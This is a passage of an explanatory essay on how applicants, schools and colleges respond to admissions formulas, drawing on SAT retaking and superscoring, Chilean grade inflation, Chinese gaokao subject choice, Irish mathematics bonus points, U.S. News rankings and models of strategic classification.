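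Retaking the test raised the chance of enrolling at a four-year college by 13 percentage points overall and by 30 points for low-income students. It did not raise enrolment at the colleges with the highest graduation rates, and most of the dispute over disclosure is about those colleges. Goodman and colleagues warn that students who retake the test to reach a round-number score may be unusually keen on college, so other students might benefit less.

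If low-income students retook the test as often as high-income students, the 250-point gap between the two groups' superscores would shrink by an estimated 23 points. The income gap in four-year enrolment among all high school graduates would shrink by an estimated 10 percent at most, provided that colleges did not raise their standards in response.

More disclosure might help applicants who don't know how colleges treat retakes. When the researchers typed "retaking the SAT is" into Google, one suggested search was "Is retaking the SAT bad?" Applicants with good advisers know that most colleges will ignore the lower score. If a college states its rule on retakes, other applicants will know it too, and a low-income student who had a bad first day can retake the test to correct a misleading score.

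### How the best of several attempts rewards luck

Suppose Fay has a true score of 1200, which is the average she would get if she sat the test many times without learning anything. Her score on any one day also depends on luck, including which questions appear, how well she slept and whether her guesses are right. Suppose luck is equally likely to add 40 points or subtract 40.

Fay is equally likely to score 1160 or 1240 each time she sits the test, so her average is 1200. If colleges count only her best score, she gains by retaking it. With two attempts, she scores 1160 both times in only one case out of four, and her best score averages 1220. With four attempts, she scores 1160 every time in only one case out of sixteen, and her best score averages 1235.

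Real luck comes in many sizes. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is close to the measurement error of the real SAT, Fay can expect the following:

| Attempts | Average best sitting | Chance of at least one score of 1250 or more | Average superscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 11% | 1200 |
| 2 | 1223 | 20% | 1232 |
| 4 | 1241 | 36% | 1258 |

The last column assumes that luck affects each section score independently by about 28 points. Superscores rise faster because Fay can combine a lucky day in mathematics with a lucky day in the verbal section. At 0.05 index points per SAT point, four attempts add about 2 points to her index if the college takes the best sitting and 2.9 if it superscores, compared with about 1 for a commercial course.

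This does harm only because some applicants sit the test more often than others. If everyone sat it four times, all applicants would gain the same 41 points on average, and the best of four would be a steadier measure than a single score, with a typical error of 28 points instead of 40. The average of the four would be better still, with a typical error of 20. But Gus, whose true score is 1230, can sit the test only once. On average, Fay's best of four beats his score by 11 points, though he is the stronger student.

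Goodman and colleagues cite a 2015 College Board survey in which nearly three quarters of the four-year colleges that used SAT scores said they considered only an applicant's highest scores. More than 80 percent of those colleges used superscores. The colleges that considered every attempt tended to be more selective.

### Rules for combining attempts

A college that publishes w still has to decide which T to multiply it by. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models how that choice changes students' behaviour. In the model, students can sit the test at most twice and divide their study time between mathematics and verbal skills. Ability means how efficiently a student turns study into knowledge. More knowledge raises the score, with diminishing returns, and luck also affects the score at each sitting. Studying and sitting the test again are both less of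 a burden for richer students. All study in the model produces real learning, so a rule should discourage only retaking the test without learning more.

If a college superscores, combining a student's best section scores from different sittings, a student who gets a lucky mathematics score on her first attempt keeps it and studies only for the verbal section before her second. If the college takes her best complete sitting, she continues to study both subjects because she has to do well in both on the same day. Superscoring also makes a bad first day less harmful, so students prepare less for it. Ling and colleagues prove these results assuming that every extra hour of study is equally burdensome. Of the two common rules, taking the best single sitting therefore rewards study more relative to luck.

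Superscoring helps students who cannot prepare for both subjects at once. If each extra hour of study is harder than the last, a student with a job may manage mathematics in the spring and verbal skills in the autumn, but not both in the same season. Some able students would then take the test only if the college superscores. Whether superscoring gives the college a stronger class depends on how many such students there are.

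Ling and colleagues also propose three corrections:

- Deduct the luck that an applicant can expect from her number of attempts. If the college superscores, Fay loses 32 points for two attempts, which cancels her average gain.
- Combine the best and worst scores, for example three quarters of the best plus one quarter of the worst. This halves the average gain from luck over two attempts.
- Deduct a different amount for each income group, so that equally able applicants have equal chances. This may be illegal in some places, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge.

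Deducting points for each extra attempt best rewards study over repetition. The deduction is the same however much a student has learned, so she keeps the benefit of studying between attempts. By contrast, if the worst score counts for a quarter, a student who studies and raises her score by 40 points gets credit for only 30. With the deduction, a student could still gain a little if she got a lucky score on her first attempt and stopped there without losing points. The college would also have to see every attempt to apply the deduction.

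The simulation is weaker evidence than the proofs. Ling and colleagues simulated 10,000 students resembling the 2025 SAT population. Only 25 students from the poorest fifth were in the top 5 percent by ability. The college turned away 19 of the 25 whether it superscored or took the best sitting. It turned away 16 when the worst score also counted, 13 with the deduction for attempts and 4 with the deduction by income group. So the choice between the two common rules made no difference to the most able poor students, though they did slightly better under superscoring in runs with other settings.

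These numbers are unreliable as forecasts. Luck in the simulation has a standard deviation of about 167 points per section, several times that of the real SAT. The baseline chance of retaking rises from 10 percent for the poorest simulated students to 90 percent for the richest, a far wider gap than Goodman and colleagues observed. The researchers also applied the deduction for attempts after the simulated students had finished, so those students could not respond to it.

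### When other applicants buy tutoring

In *Gaming a Selective Admissions System*, Lee and Suen (2021) model a university that sees only whether each applicant's score is high or low. Well-prepared applicants always score high. The others score low unless they pay for tutoring, which gets them a high score but teaches them nothing. The university knows that some high scorers have had tutoring but cannot tell which. If it has fewer places than high scorers, it chooses among them at random.

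Suppose there are 1,000 applicants for 200 places, and 400 of them are well prepared. Without tutoring, each well-prepared applicant has a one in two chance of a place. Suppose also that a place is worth $30,000 to every applicant, and that the cost of tutoring, in time and money, varies evenly from nothing to $30,000 among the other 600. If 200 of them buy tutoring, there are 600 high scorers, each with a one in three chance of a place. Tutoring is then worth $10,000, and exactly 200 applicants can get it for less than that. A third of the places go to applicants who are not well prepared, and each well-prepared applicant's chance falls from one in two to one in three.

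Lee and Suen show that tutoring resembles an arms race, as many people say, only while places outnumber high scorers. Each family's tutoring then gives the next more reason to follow. With 1,000 applicants, 700 places and no tutoring, the 400 high scorers all get in and the 600 low scorers compete for the remaining 300 places, so a high score raises an applicant's chance from one half to certainty. If 200 of the low scorers become high scorers through tutoring, the other 400 compete for 100 places. A high score now raises their chance from a quarter to certainty, so tutoring is more attractive. When high scorers outnumber places, each new tutored applicant makes a high score less valuable and tutoring less attractive.

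A university that tries to relieve the pressure by adding places can therefore get more gaming:

| | 200 places | 350 places |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who buy tutoring | 200 | 300 |
| Applicants with a high score | 600 | 700 |
| Chance of a place with a high score | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Places that go to tutored applicants | 67 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues found that effort cancels out when it is equally burdensome for everyone. In Lee and Suen's model, tutoring costs some applicants less than others, and those applicants take the places that well-prepared applicants lose. Competition also limits how much harm publishing the weights can do at a very selective college. If a published weight persuades more applicants that tutoring is worthwhile, each of them lowers the return for the rest, so the total response is smaller than Cara's calculation suggests.

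However, the model exaggerates the effect of tutoring. In the model, tutoring raises any applicant's score to that of the best-prepared applicants, whereas a real course adds perhaps 20 or 30 points and changes the decision only for applicants who were already close to admission.

Lee and Suen also consider the case where high schools select their students too. If the university abolishes its entrance examination, families put more effort into gaming earlier measures, such as high school entrance tests or course grades, and the university ends up with weaker students. Lowering the weight on the test moves some of the gaming elsewhere, so the test has to be compared with whatever would replace it.

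### Essays, activities and family income

Test scores follow family income closely. Ling and colleagues calculate from the College Board's 2025 figures that the richest fifth of SAT takers outscored the poorest fifth by 134 points in mathematics and 129 in the verbal section. Commercial courses can explain only a small part of this gap. Even if everyone in the richest fifth took a course worth 24 points and nobody in the poorest fifth did, courses would account for less than a tenth of the combined 263 points. Brookings also attributes most of the gap to years of unequal schooling and other advantages, and notes that grades and course-taking show class gaps too.

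Ling and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Alvero and colleagues of 60,000 undergraduate applications, which found that the content and style of essays were strongly related to both household income and SAT scores. Paid help may not be the cause, since a student whose family travels has different things to write about. But a college that moved weight from the test to essays to help poorer applicants would still be relying on something related to income.

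Lee and Suen note that parents also hire coaches to package whole applications. A coach can help with a list of activities as easily as with an essay, whereas an applicant can take the SAT without anyone rewriting her answers. Many activities also cost money, and a student who works after school or looks after younger siblings has fewer afternoons for them.

### Test preparation where the weights are secret

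American families already spend heavily on test preparation without knowing the weights. In one review, Brookings calls it a multibillion-dollar industry and describes information on how colleges use scores as scarce. The number of private tutoring centres in the United States, which also teach ordinary school subjects, rose from about 3,000 in 1997 to 10,000 in 2022. The test-preparation industry also survived the pandemic, when the share of colleges on the Common App, a shared application form, that required test scores fell from 55 percent to 5 percent.

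Tutoring is more common in some countries where examinations dominate admissions. Lee and Suen cite an estimate that South Koreans spend $20 billion a year on it. They also cite survey data in which 17 percent of American 15-year-olds had some kind of tutoring in 2012, compared with more than 40 percent in countries such as Turkey and Greece. A test that decides nearly everything would attract tutoring whether or not the government published the formula, so these figures don't show that secrecy would reduce it. To separate the effect of publishing a weight from the effect of the weight itself, someone would have to observe similar applicants before and after a college announced a weight it had already been using.

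Applicants can still aim at a rule they have imagined when the real one is secret. Goodman and colleagues looked for admissions and scholarship rules that could explain why students retook the test to reach a round total on the 2400-point scale. They found none, because every threshold they could identify used only the mathematics and reading sections. Some students may have been right to suspect that a busy admissions officer sees 1290 and 1300 differently. If a college published a weight and kept to it, those students would know that going from 1290 to 1300 counted for no more than any other ten-point gain.

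## Grade inflation and subject choice where the formula is public

Chile, China and Ireland rank university applicants by public formulas, and all three have changed them since 2012, so researchers can compare how students and schools behaved before and after each change. People responded every time, but seldom by preparing harder for a test. Chilean teachers gave higher grades, students in two parts of China avoided physics, and Irish students signed up for harder mathematics, as the authorities there had hoped.

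### Chile: a heavier weight on grades

In Chile, universities that together enrol more than 70 percent of first-year university students choose them through one central system. Each degree programme ranks applicants by a weighted sum of entrance-test scores and school record. Barrios (2017) notes in *Desigualdad en la Universidad* that each programme sets its own weights, and that applicants can read them before they sit the test.

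Until 2012 the school record counted once in the sum, as the student's grade average converted into points. In June 2012 the council of university rectors announced a second component, the ranking score, starting with the 2013 admissions. It compared a student's average with the averages of the three previous classes at her school. Her ranking score equalled her grade score if she was below their mean and included a bonus if she was above it. The bonus reached its maximum at the level of the best students in those classes. The aim was to reward students who had done well with whatever teaching their school offered.

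The ranking score was based on grades, so adding it also made grades count for more. Eyzaguirre, Gazmuri and San Martín (2021), in *Sesgo socioeconómico en las Notas de Enseñanza Media*, put the average weight on the school record at 30 percent in 2011 and about 40 percent in 2019. The average weight on the tests therefore fell from about 70 percent to about 60.

In Chile, anyone can work out what a slightly better grade is worth. The undersecretariat for higher education (Subsecretaría de Educación Superior) publishes a table that converts grade averages into points, to the hundredth of a grade. The version for 2026 and 2027, *Establece tablas de conversión para determinar el puntaje de equivalencia* (2025), gives a student at an ordinary academic day school 572 points for an average of 5.5 out of 7 and 599 for a 5.6. If her average is below her school's past mean, her ranking score rises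 with her grade score. If those two scores together carry 40 percent of the weight, the extra tenth adds about 11 points to her index. She would need 18 more points on each test to gain as much.

In the earlier example, Cara had to work for each grade point. But a Chilean teacher can give a whole class an extra tenth of a point by marking a little more generously, without the students doing any more work.

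### Learning or inflation?

Grades could have risen after 2012 because students worked harder when grades mattered more, or because schools relaxed their marking. Fajnzylber, Lara and León (2019), in *Increased learning or GPA inflation?*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, and a second method that calculates how much students stood to gain from the new formula. Grades rose among both strong and weak students, and rose more in schools where the ranking score offered a larger reward. The increases were unrelated to any improvement in achievement. Fajnzylber and colleagues conclude that the reform caused grade inflation rather than learning.

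The second of these findings is less secure than the other two. In an earlier version of the paper, Fajnzylber, Lara and León (2018) reported that grades had risen "independently of the incentive structure". The difference matters because a larger rise where the reward was larger is good evidence that the reward caused it. If grades rose equally everywhere, the reform could still be the cause, since a teacher may find it easier to raise everyone's grades than to favour the students who would benefit. But anything else that affected all high schools after 2012 could also explain the rise.

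González and Johnson (2018), in *Políticas de inclusión universitaria y comportamiento estratégico en educación secundaria*, followed roughly 850,000 students a year from 2007 to 2015. They compared high school grades with eighth-grade marks in the same schools, because eighth-grade marks do not count for university. After the reform, high school grades rose by about a tenth of a point relative to eighth-grade marks. The rise was similar in schools where many students took the entrance test and in schools where few did, which again suggests that teachers were not targeting the students with the most to gain. A few students also changed schools to get a better ranking score. González and Johnson describe both responses as relatively small.

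Eyzaguirre and colleagues compared students with equal test results instead. Chilean tenth-graders sit a national test called SIMCE, which universities do not use for admission. For each student who took it in 2012, the researchers found the student at the same school in 2017 with the most similar scores, and compared the two students' grades. If marking standards had not changed, the differences should have averaged about zero. Average grades had risen in most schools:

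| Type of school | Schools where grades rose for students with similar SIMCE scores | Schools where grades rose for students with a similar position in their class on SIMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 77% | 75% |
| Private with public subsidy | 74% | 73% |
| Private, fee-paying | 84% | 78% |

The comparison used only SIMCE mathematics and language scores, while the grades covered all subjects, so a student who began to work harder at history would have looked like a case of grade inflation. This is less likely to have happened in three quarters of schools without also raising mathematics or language scores.

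Researchers disagree about which schools inflated grades most. González and Johnson found the largest rise in municipal schools, which have the poorest students, and the smallest in fee-paying schools. Eyzaguirre and colleagues found the largest rise in fee-paying schools when they compared students with similar scores, but found more of the largest rises in municipal schools when they compared students with similar positions. This may be partly because fee-paying schools had little room left to raise grades. Their average grade was already 5.9 in 2012, against 5.3 in municipal schools. By 2019 the averages were 6.1 and 5.6, and grades in fee-paying schools had bunched near the top of the scale.

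Generous marking may have helped students get into university. Eyzaguirre and colleagues found that, among schools with similar test results, one point of grade inflation was associated with a university enrolment rate about 6 percentage points higher. A quarter of a point, which 953 of 2,566 schools exceeded, would correspond to about 1.5 percentage points. The association was stronger for programmes that gave the school record at least 40 percent of the weight, as one would expect if inflated grades helped students win places. They warn that these are correlations. The association also disappears without adjusting for test results, and when they looked at each type of school separately, it was clear only in subsidised private schools.

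### What happened when the weight rose again

Starting with 2021 admissions, Chilean programmes could give grades and the ranking score up to 70 percent of the total weight combined. A policy brief from the Universidad del Desarrollo in Santiago (UDD, 2024) reports that the share of programmes giving them at least half of the weight rose from about 37 percent to about 49 percent. Fee-paying schools widened their lead over public schools in grade scores, and scores within fee-paying schools became more alike. According to the brief, there is no conclusive evidence that the admissions rules alone were responsible. The pandemic disrupted schooling at the same time, although grades had begun to rise years earlier.

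Rodríguez Garcés, Romero Garrido and Espinosa Valenzuela (2025), in *¿Mayor aprendizaje o inflación de calificaciones?*, compared about 250,000 tenth-graders in each of 2014, 2018 and 2022. Teachers' grades kept rising while SIMCE scores in language and mathematics stayed roughly flat. The gap grew most clearly in schools with richer students. The study had no comparison group unaffected by the admissions rules, so it is better evidence that grades diverged from test results than that the weights caused the divergence.

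The share of graduates with an average above 6.0 rose from 20 percent in 2011 to 41 percent in 2023, according to a summary of Chilean press reports by AACRAO, the American association of college registrars and admissions officers. Members of the official committee on university access concluded that the ranking score no longer distinguished well between applicants. Eyzaguirre and colleagues found that two students who finished at the same percentile of their own schools could have ranking scores more than 300 points apart, because one school marked more generously than the other.

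The committee decided to score position alone. Under the new rule, in the Subsecretaría de Educación Superior's *Modifica Resolución N° 5.250 exenta, de 2022* (2025), officials will compare the applicant's grade in each of the four years of high school with the grades that students at the same school received in the same year of study over the three previous years. They will convert her position among those grades into a score between 458 and 1000, then average the four scores. The rule takes effect with the 2028 admissions, and amendments that the Subsecretaría de Educación Superior (2026) published in June 2026 did not change that date.

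The new rule weakens the incentive to inflate grades but does not remove it. Suppose a student with a 5.8 ranks above 60 of the 100 earlier students in her school's comparison group. If her teachers add 0.2 to everyone's grade this year, she might rank above 70, and her classmates would move up too because the rule does not compare them with one another. After three years the whole comparison group has the higher grades, so the same work puts a student back above 60 unless the school inflates grades further.

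Ties are also a problem, because an applicant who ties with earlier students gets the best of their places. If 30 of the 100 earlier students had a perfect 7.0, every student who now gets a 7.0 takes the top place and the maximum score. A school that gives many perfect grades can therefore keep its advantage permanently. The ordinary grade score also keeps its own weight in the index, so a higher mark will still earn points directly. One committee member, the rector of the University of Concepción, worried that the reform could increase grade inflation in the short run.

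### China: avoiding physics

The gaokao is China's national university entrance exam. Students used to take compulsory papers in Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, and choose either an arts paper or a science paper. In 2014 the government began a trial in Shanghai and Zhejiang province that let students choose any three subjects from a list of six or seven. About 340,000 students sat the new version in 2017, according to the British Council's *An update on reforms to China's Gaokao university entrance examination*.

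The reform also changed how examiners scored the chosen subjects. Shanghai sorted the students in each subject into 11 levels, each with a fixed percentage of them, as Yang describes in *Changes to be made for college entrance*. Zhejiang also awarded points on a curve. A student's points in physics therefore depended on who else took physics.

This can drive students out of a subject step by step. Suppose 100 students take physics and one of them comes 60th, which puts her in the top 60 percent. If the 20 weakest students switch to geography, she still comes 60th, but out of 80, so she is only in the top 75 percent. She loses points although her physics is as good as before. She may then switch as well, which makes things worse for the students just above her. In the earlier model, physics carried the same weight as any other chosen subject, but c, the effort needed for one more point, was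 higher and rose as others left.

Students did avoid physics. China Daily's *Students steer clear of physics in gaokao* (2017) reports that about 80,000 of Zhejiang's 290,000 candidates in 2017, or 27.5 percent, had chosen it. In Shanghai the share was 30 percent. Caixin Global (2018) reports that the number sitting Zhejiang's high school physics exam fell to 12,000 in November 2016, from about 75,000 in past years. But that number comes from social media and covers a single sitting, so it is a poor guide to how many students gave up the subject.

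These are simple counts, without a comparison group, and the reform changed two things at once. Some students may have dropped physics because they disliked it and could now keep the other sciences without it. But dropping it also ruled out university courses that require physics, and Prest, an analyst at the British Council, notes that more courses require it than any other optional subject. That so many students dropped it anyway suggests that they cared about the effect on their scores.

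Hardly any of this was gaming in the usual sense. Students who chose geography studied it, and their scores reflected what they had learned. The harm was that universities had fewer applicants prepared for science and engineering. An index that treats points in different subjects as interchangeable can cause this even if nobody cheats or crams.

Officials first adjusted the rules and then restricted students' choice of subjects. Zhejiang moved exams back to give students more time to prepare. Other provinces postponed the new format, and according to Prest, local media gave the imbalance in subject choices as the main reason. In 2019, eight provincial-level regions that had been due to adopt the format announced a different version, in which students had to take either physics or history and could freely choose only the other two subjects (British Council, *Structure of China's new-format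 Gaokao examination changed in some provinces*, 2019). Sixth Tone reports that many majors that had required physics or chemistry later began to require both. By May 2025, most provinces had some form of the new gaokao, according to Caixin Global (2025).

None of these remedies involved hiding the scoring rule. Officials instead made it harder to be admitted without the subjects that universities wanted.

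### Ireland: paying for harder mathematics

Irish students apply to university with points from their Leaving Certificate, the final school examination. They can take most subjects at higher or ordinary level, and their six best results count. Since 2012, students who score at least 40 percent in higher-level mathematics have received 25 extra points. *Bonus Points for Higher Level Leaving Certificate Mathematics*, from the applications office (CAO), gives the example of an H6, the lowest qualifying grade, which is worth 46 points in other subjects and 71 in mathematics.

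More students have taken the higher level, as the authorities wanted. *Widening access to advanced mathematics*, a study of teachers' views, puts the share of school leavers taking it at 16 percent in 2011, 32.9 percent in 2019 and 36 percent in 2024. The Journal (2018) reports that boys and girls contributed about equally to the increase up to 2018, and that 92 percent of those who sat the exam that year passed and earned the bonus.

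Ireland also introduced a new mathematics curriculum in 2012, which may explain some of the rise. But more than two thirds of students surveyed for a 2025 report said the bonus points were their main reason for choosing the higher level, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bonus points for Leaving Cert higher-level maths*. Nobody has compared these students with similar ones who were not offered a bonus, though a subject's share rarely doubles in eight years without a strong cause.

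It is harder to say whether they learned more mathematics, because the exam grades changed meaning. Irish examiners keep the share of students at each grade roughly constant from year to year. Suppose 10 percent of higher-level candidates always get the top grade. That is 1.6 percent of all school leavers when 16 percent take the exam, and 3.6 percent when 36 percent take it. If the newcomers are weaker on average, students now need less mathematics to get the same grade.

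O'Meara, Treacy and Prendergast conclude in their 2025 report that high grades have become less of a challenge and that standards appear to have declined, as quoted in the Irish Times' *Leaving Cert maths* (2025). According to the report's summary on the website of EPI-STEM, a research centre for science and mathematics education, classes also move more slowly, and many students who struggle with mathematics now take the higher level, often to their detriment.

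Students as a whole may know as much mathematics as before, or more, even if the standard for each grade has fallen. A student who would have taken the ordinary level may learn more in a slower higher-level class than she would have in an ordinary-level one, though a strong student in the same class may learn less. A university sees only the grade, which has become a weaker sign of preparation even if many of the students who earned it are better prepared than they would have been.

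The bonus is flat, so a student who just reaches 40 percent gets the same 25 points as one with a perfect score. It therefore gives students a strong reason to pass but no further reason to do well. The researchers recommended that policymakers redesign it to weaken the incentive to aim for a low pass. Officials had kept the flat 25 points when a new grading scale replaced the old one after 2016, and moved the threshold to the equivalent grade.

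### Colleges that respond to published weights

*U.S. News & World Report* scores American colleges themselves every year, using measures and weights that it publishes, and a college's position affects who enrols. Education Week (2000) describes a study by the economists Monks and Ehrenberg in which colleges that fell in the ranking attracted fewer of the students they had admitted, and students with weaker records. A move of five places was associated with a change of 5.5 points in the average SAT score. Colleges responded by adjusting financial aid, and a move of ten places was associated with a change of about 4 percent in the size of aid packages.

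Individual weights create more specific temptations than the ranking as a whole. Until 2023, class size made up 8 percent of the *U.S. News* score. The magazine sorted classes into five bands, from fewer than 20 students to 50 or more, and gave more credit for smaller classes. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, notes that *U.S. News* did not reveal how much each band counted, perhaps to discourage gaming. Even without that information, a college could tell from the public bands that cutting a class from 20 students to 19 would help and that cutting it from 19 to 15 would not.

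The investigation also found that what a measure leaves out can matter as much as its weight. Graduation rates and other outcomes made up more than a third of the ranking but excluded transfer students, and Columbia had many of them. If they had been included, Columbia's performance on some and perhaps most of these outcomes would have fallen sharply. A college could therefore look better on a heavily weighted measure without teaching anyone better, although the findings don't show that Columbia took transfer students to protect its rank.

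In its 2023 revision, *U.S. News* removed class size, alumni giving, the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field, and students' high school class standing from its formula. Together, these had made up 16 percent of the formula, according to BestColleges' *U.S. News Adjusts Rankings Methodology, Emphasizes Diversity*. The magazine also stopped relying mainly on data that colleges supplied, as Kelchen (2023) explains in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*. It continued to publish its weights after these changes.

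### Changing a weight and disclosing one

These four cases do not settle whether publishing weights invites gaming, because none of them involved publishing a weight that had been secret. In each, the formula was already public, and then somebody changed it.

| Case | What changed | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Heavier weight on grades, lighter weight on tests | Grading, with little sign of extra learning |
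| Shanghai and Zhejiang | Free choice of subjects, scored by rank | Choice of subject |
| Ireland | 25 extra points for passing harder mathematics | Choice of level, probably some learning, and later the standard behind each grade |
| *U.S. News* | Measures and weights, revised over time | Financial aid, and an incentive to manage what colleges report |

In the earlier model, a student who learns a secret weight changes her gain on a feature by (w − guess) / c. If the weight was public all along and the college changes it, her gain changes by

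(new weight − old weight) / c

Both expressions contain c, so the Chilean and Irish evidence can show how strongly people respond to a change in their beliefs about a weight, but not how far applicants' guesses about a secret weight are from the truth. Publishing an American college's weight on grades could have an effect like that of Chile's reform only if applicants and their schools had underestimated that weight.

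Chile's formula also covered most of the country's university places, so a school that marked generously helped nearly all of its students who applied to university. A single American college that published its weights would give most high schools much less reason to change how they grade, because few of their students apply there. Applicants might still respond, since a student can retake a test to get into one college.

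None of the four cases involved a heavier weight on a general admissions test such as the SAT. In Chile, weight shifted from tests to grades, and the gaming that followed was in the grades. Lee and Suen predicted something similar for a university that gives up its entrance examination. The Chilean results are therefore a stronger warning against moving weight from tests to grades than against publishing the weight a college already puts on tests.

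## How unequal resources change who is admitted

Hana starts with the same preparation, test score and grades as Cara, the applicant in the earlier worked example. But Hana has a job after school and no tutor, so her c_T is 0.10, while Cara's is 0.05. Both have a c_G of 0.1 and know w. As before, each test point adds 0.2 to an applicant's preparation and each grade point adds 1.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
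|---|---|---|
| Test points Cara gains | 10 | 16 |
| Test points Hana gains | 5 | 8 |
| Grade points each gains | 5 | 2 |
| Cara's lead in the index | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Cara's lead in preparation | 1 | 1.6 |

Cara's lead in the index is

w × (w / 0.05 − w / 0.10) = 10 × w²

For any two costs, the lead is w² times the difference between the applicants' values of 1/c_T. The weight is squared because increasing it widens the difference in test points and also makes each point count for more. Raising w by 60 percent, from 0.5 to 0.8, increases Cara's lead by 156 percent.

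The lead can keep a better applicant from getting a place. Suppose Hana starts 4 points ahead of Cara in each of test score, grades and preparation. At w = 0.5, Hana finishes 1.5 index points ahead and gets the place. At w = 0.8, she finishes 2.4 points behind and Cara gets it, even though Hana is still better prepared by 2.4 points. Cara gets the place whenever the weight is above about 0.63.

Lowering the weight on the test doesn't always narrow the gap, because grades may also take more effort for Hana than for Cara. If Hana's c_G is 0.2, Cara's lead falls from 6.6 points at w = 0.8 to 3.75 at w = 0.5 and a minimum of 3.3 at w = 1/3, then rises to 5 if the college ignores the test (w = 0).

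Ling and colleagues prove that students who face a higher cost for retaking a test study more before the first sitting, because they can rely less on another chance. But poorer students often face higher costs for studying too, which tends to make them study less.

### How much publication adds to the gap

If the weight is secret and both applicants make the same guess about it, Cara's lead is

10 × w × guess

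Suppose the weight on test scores, w, is 0.8. If both applicants guess 0.5, the richer applicant leads by 4 points before the college announces the weight and by 6.4 points afterwards. If both guess 0.9, the announcement reduces her lead from 7.2 points to 6.4. Secrecy also adds a further gap if richer applicants guess the weight more accurately than poorer ones.

The critics of disclosure have their strongest case when applicants had guessed the weight far too low. Even then, 4 points of Cara's 6.4-point lead existed before the college published the weight. A college worried about the other 2.4 points could publish a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Cara would then lead by 3.6 points, less than the 4 points she led by when the weight was 0.8 and secret.

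### Mistakes that favour the same group

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models a decision-maker, such as a university, that publishes a cutoff score and accepts everyone who reaches it. Applicants in the model can raise their scores only by gaming. The university knows how much effort a higher score takes in each of two groups, but it must use the same cutoff for both.

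Suppose an applicant is qualified if she would score at least 60 without tutoring, and every applicant values a place at $10,000. Tutoring costs advantaged applicants $500 for each point it adds to their scores, and disadvantaged applicants $1,000. Advantaged applicants will therefore buy up to 20 points if that gets them in, and disadvantaged applicants up to 10.

| Cutoff | Untutored score an advantaged applicant needs | Untutored score a disadvantaged applicant needs | The university's mistakes |
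|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Accepts unqualified applicants from both groups |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Accepts unqualified advantaged applicants |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Accepts some unqualified advantaged applicants and rejects some qualified disadvantaged ones |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Rejects qualified disadvantaged applicants |

Lowering the cutoff below 70 admits more unqualified applicants but no more qualified ones, and raising it above 80 rejects more qualified applicants but no more unqualified ones. The university will therefore choose a cutoff from 70 to 80, depending on which mistake it considers worse. Hu and colleagues prove that at every cutoff in this range, any unqualified applicants admitted are advantaged and any qualified applicants rejected are disadvantaged.

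The result also holds for an index of several features if each further point on a feature costs the same as the last. An applicant then puts all her effort into the feature with the highest weight relative to its cost. If that feature is the test score, an advantaged applicant who spends the full $10,000 adds 20 × w to her index and a disadvantaged one adds 10 × w. The gap of 10 × w grows in proportion to the weight. In Cara and Hana's case, it grows with the square of the weight because points are assumed to get harder to gain.

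Publishing the weights matters because applicants who know the cutoff spend only what they need to reach it. If they had to guess, some would spend too little and others too much, but raising a score by one point would still cost one group twice as much as the other.

If tutoring teaches algebra, however, some of the advantaged applicants who look like mistakes in the table really have become qualified. Hu and colleagues argue that unequal access to real improvement may be worse than unequal access to gaming, because the resulting inequality looks deserved.

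### How a subsidy can backfire

Hu and colleagues prove that paying for disadvantaged applicants' tutoring to offset unequal resources can leave some advantaged and some disadvantaged applicants worse off and benefit only the university.

In the paper's main example, rescaled here to 0 to 100, advantaged applicants are qualified if they would score at least 40 without tutoring. For disadvantaged applicants the threshold is 30, because the same ability can produce a lower score in a group with fewer opportunities. The groups are the same size, and scores are spread evenly. Without a subsidy, the university does best with a cutoff of 39.8. It then judges every disadvantaged applicant correctly but accepts unqualified advantaged applicants whose untutored scores are between 27.2 and 40.

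If the university can offer a subsidy, it pays 44 percent of disadvantaged applicants' costs and raises the cutoff to 54.6. It now judges every advantaged applicant correctly, but it rejects qualified disadvantaged applicants with untutored scores from 30 to 34.8, all of whom it would have accepted without the subsidy. The disadvantaged applicants who still get in pay more. One with an untutored score of 35 used to need 4.8 more points, which cost her about 47 percent of what a place is worth to her. She now needs 19.6 more points, which cost her about 99 percent even after the subsidy.

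Before the subsidy, a cutoff as high as 54.6 would have shut out too many qualified disadvantaged applicants to be worthwhile for the university. The subsidy helps enough of them reach the higher cutoff that the university gains by being stricter, but the stricter cutoff hurts disadvantaged applicants more than the subsidy helps them.

Hu and colleagues show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. A university can prevent it by keeping its cutoff the same. A selective college with a fixed number of places has less control, because its cutoff rises automatically when more applicants raise their scores.

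### The price of guarding against gaming

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of an admission rule as the least that a qualified applicant would have to spend to get in, averaged over all qualified applicants. They prove that if a university raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, its decisions become more accurate up to a point, but the burden keeps increasing.

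In the earlier example, a test point costs advantaged applicants $500 and disadvantaged applicants $1,000. If qualified applicants' untutored scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100 in both groups, a quarter of them fall short of a cutoff of 70, by 5 points on average. The burden is then $625 per qualified applicant in the advantaged group and $1,250 in the disadvantaged group. With a cutoff of 80, half of them fall short, by 10 points on average, and the burdens are $2,500 and $5,000.

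If each point costs the disadvantaged group κ times as much and qualified applicants in the two groups have similar scores, the difference between the burdens is

(κ − 1) × burden on the advantaged group

Here κ is 2, so the difference rises from $625 to $2,500. Milli and colleagues prove that a stricter cutoff can also widen the difference when both groups face the same costs, if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. They found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They had no data on the cost of raising a credit score, so they assumed a range.

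The size of the burden depends partly on its definition. A qualified disadvantaged applicant with an untutored score of 60 would need $20,000 of tutoring to reach 80, twice what the place is worth to her. She would give up, but the burden still includes the full $20,000. Milli and colleagues chose this measure because it does not assume that applicants respond optimally. If they had measured what applicants gain after costs, disadvantaged applicants would still do worse, but the gap would not always grow as the cutoff rose, because someone who gives up loses only the place.

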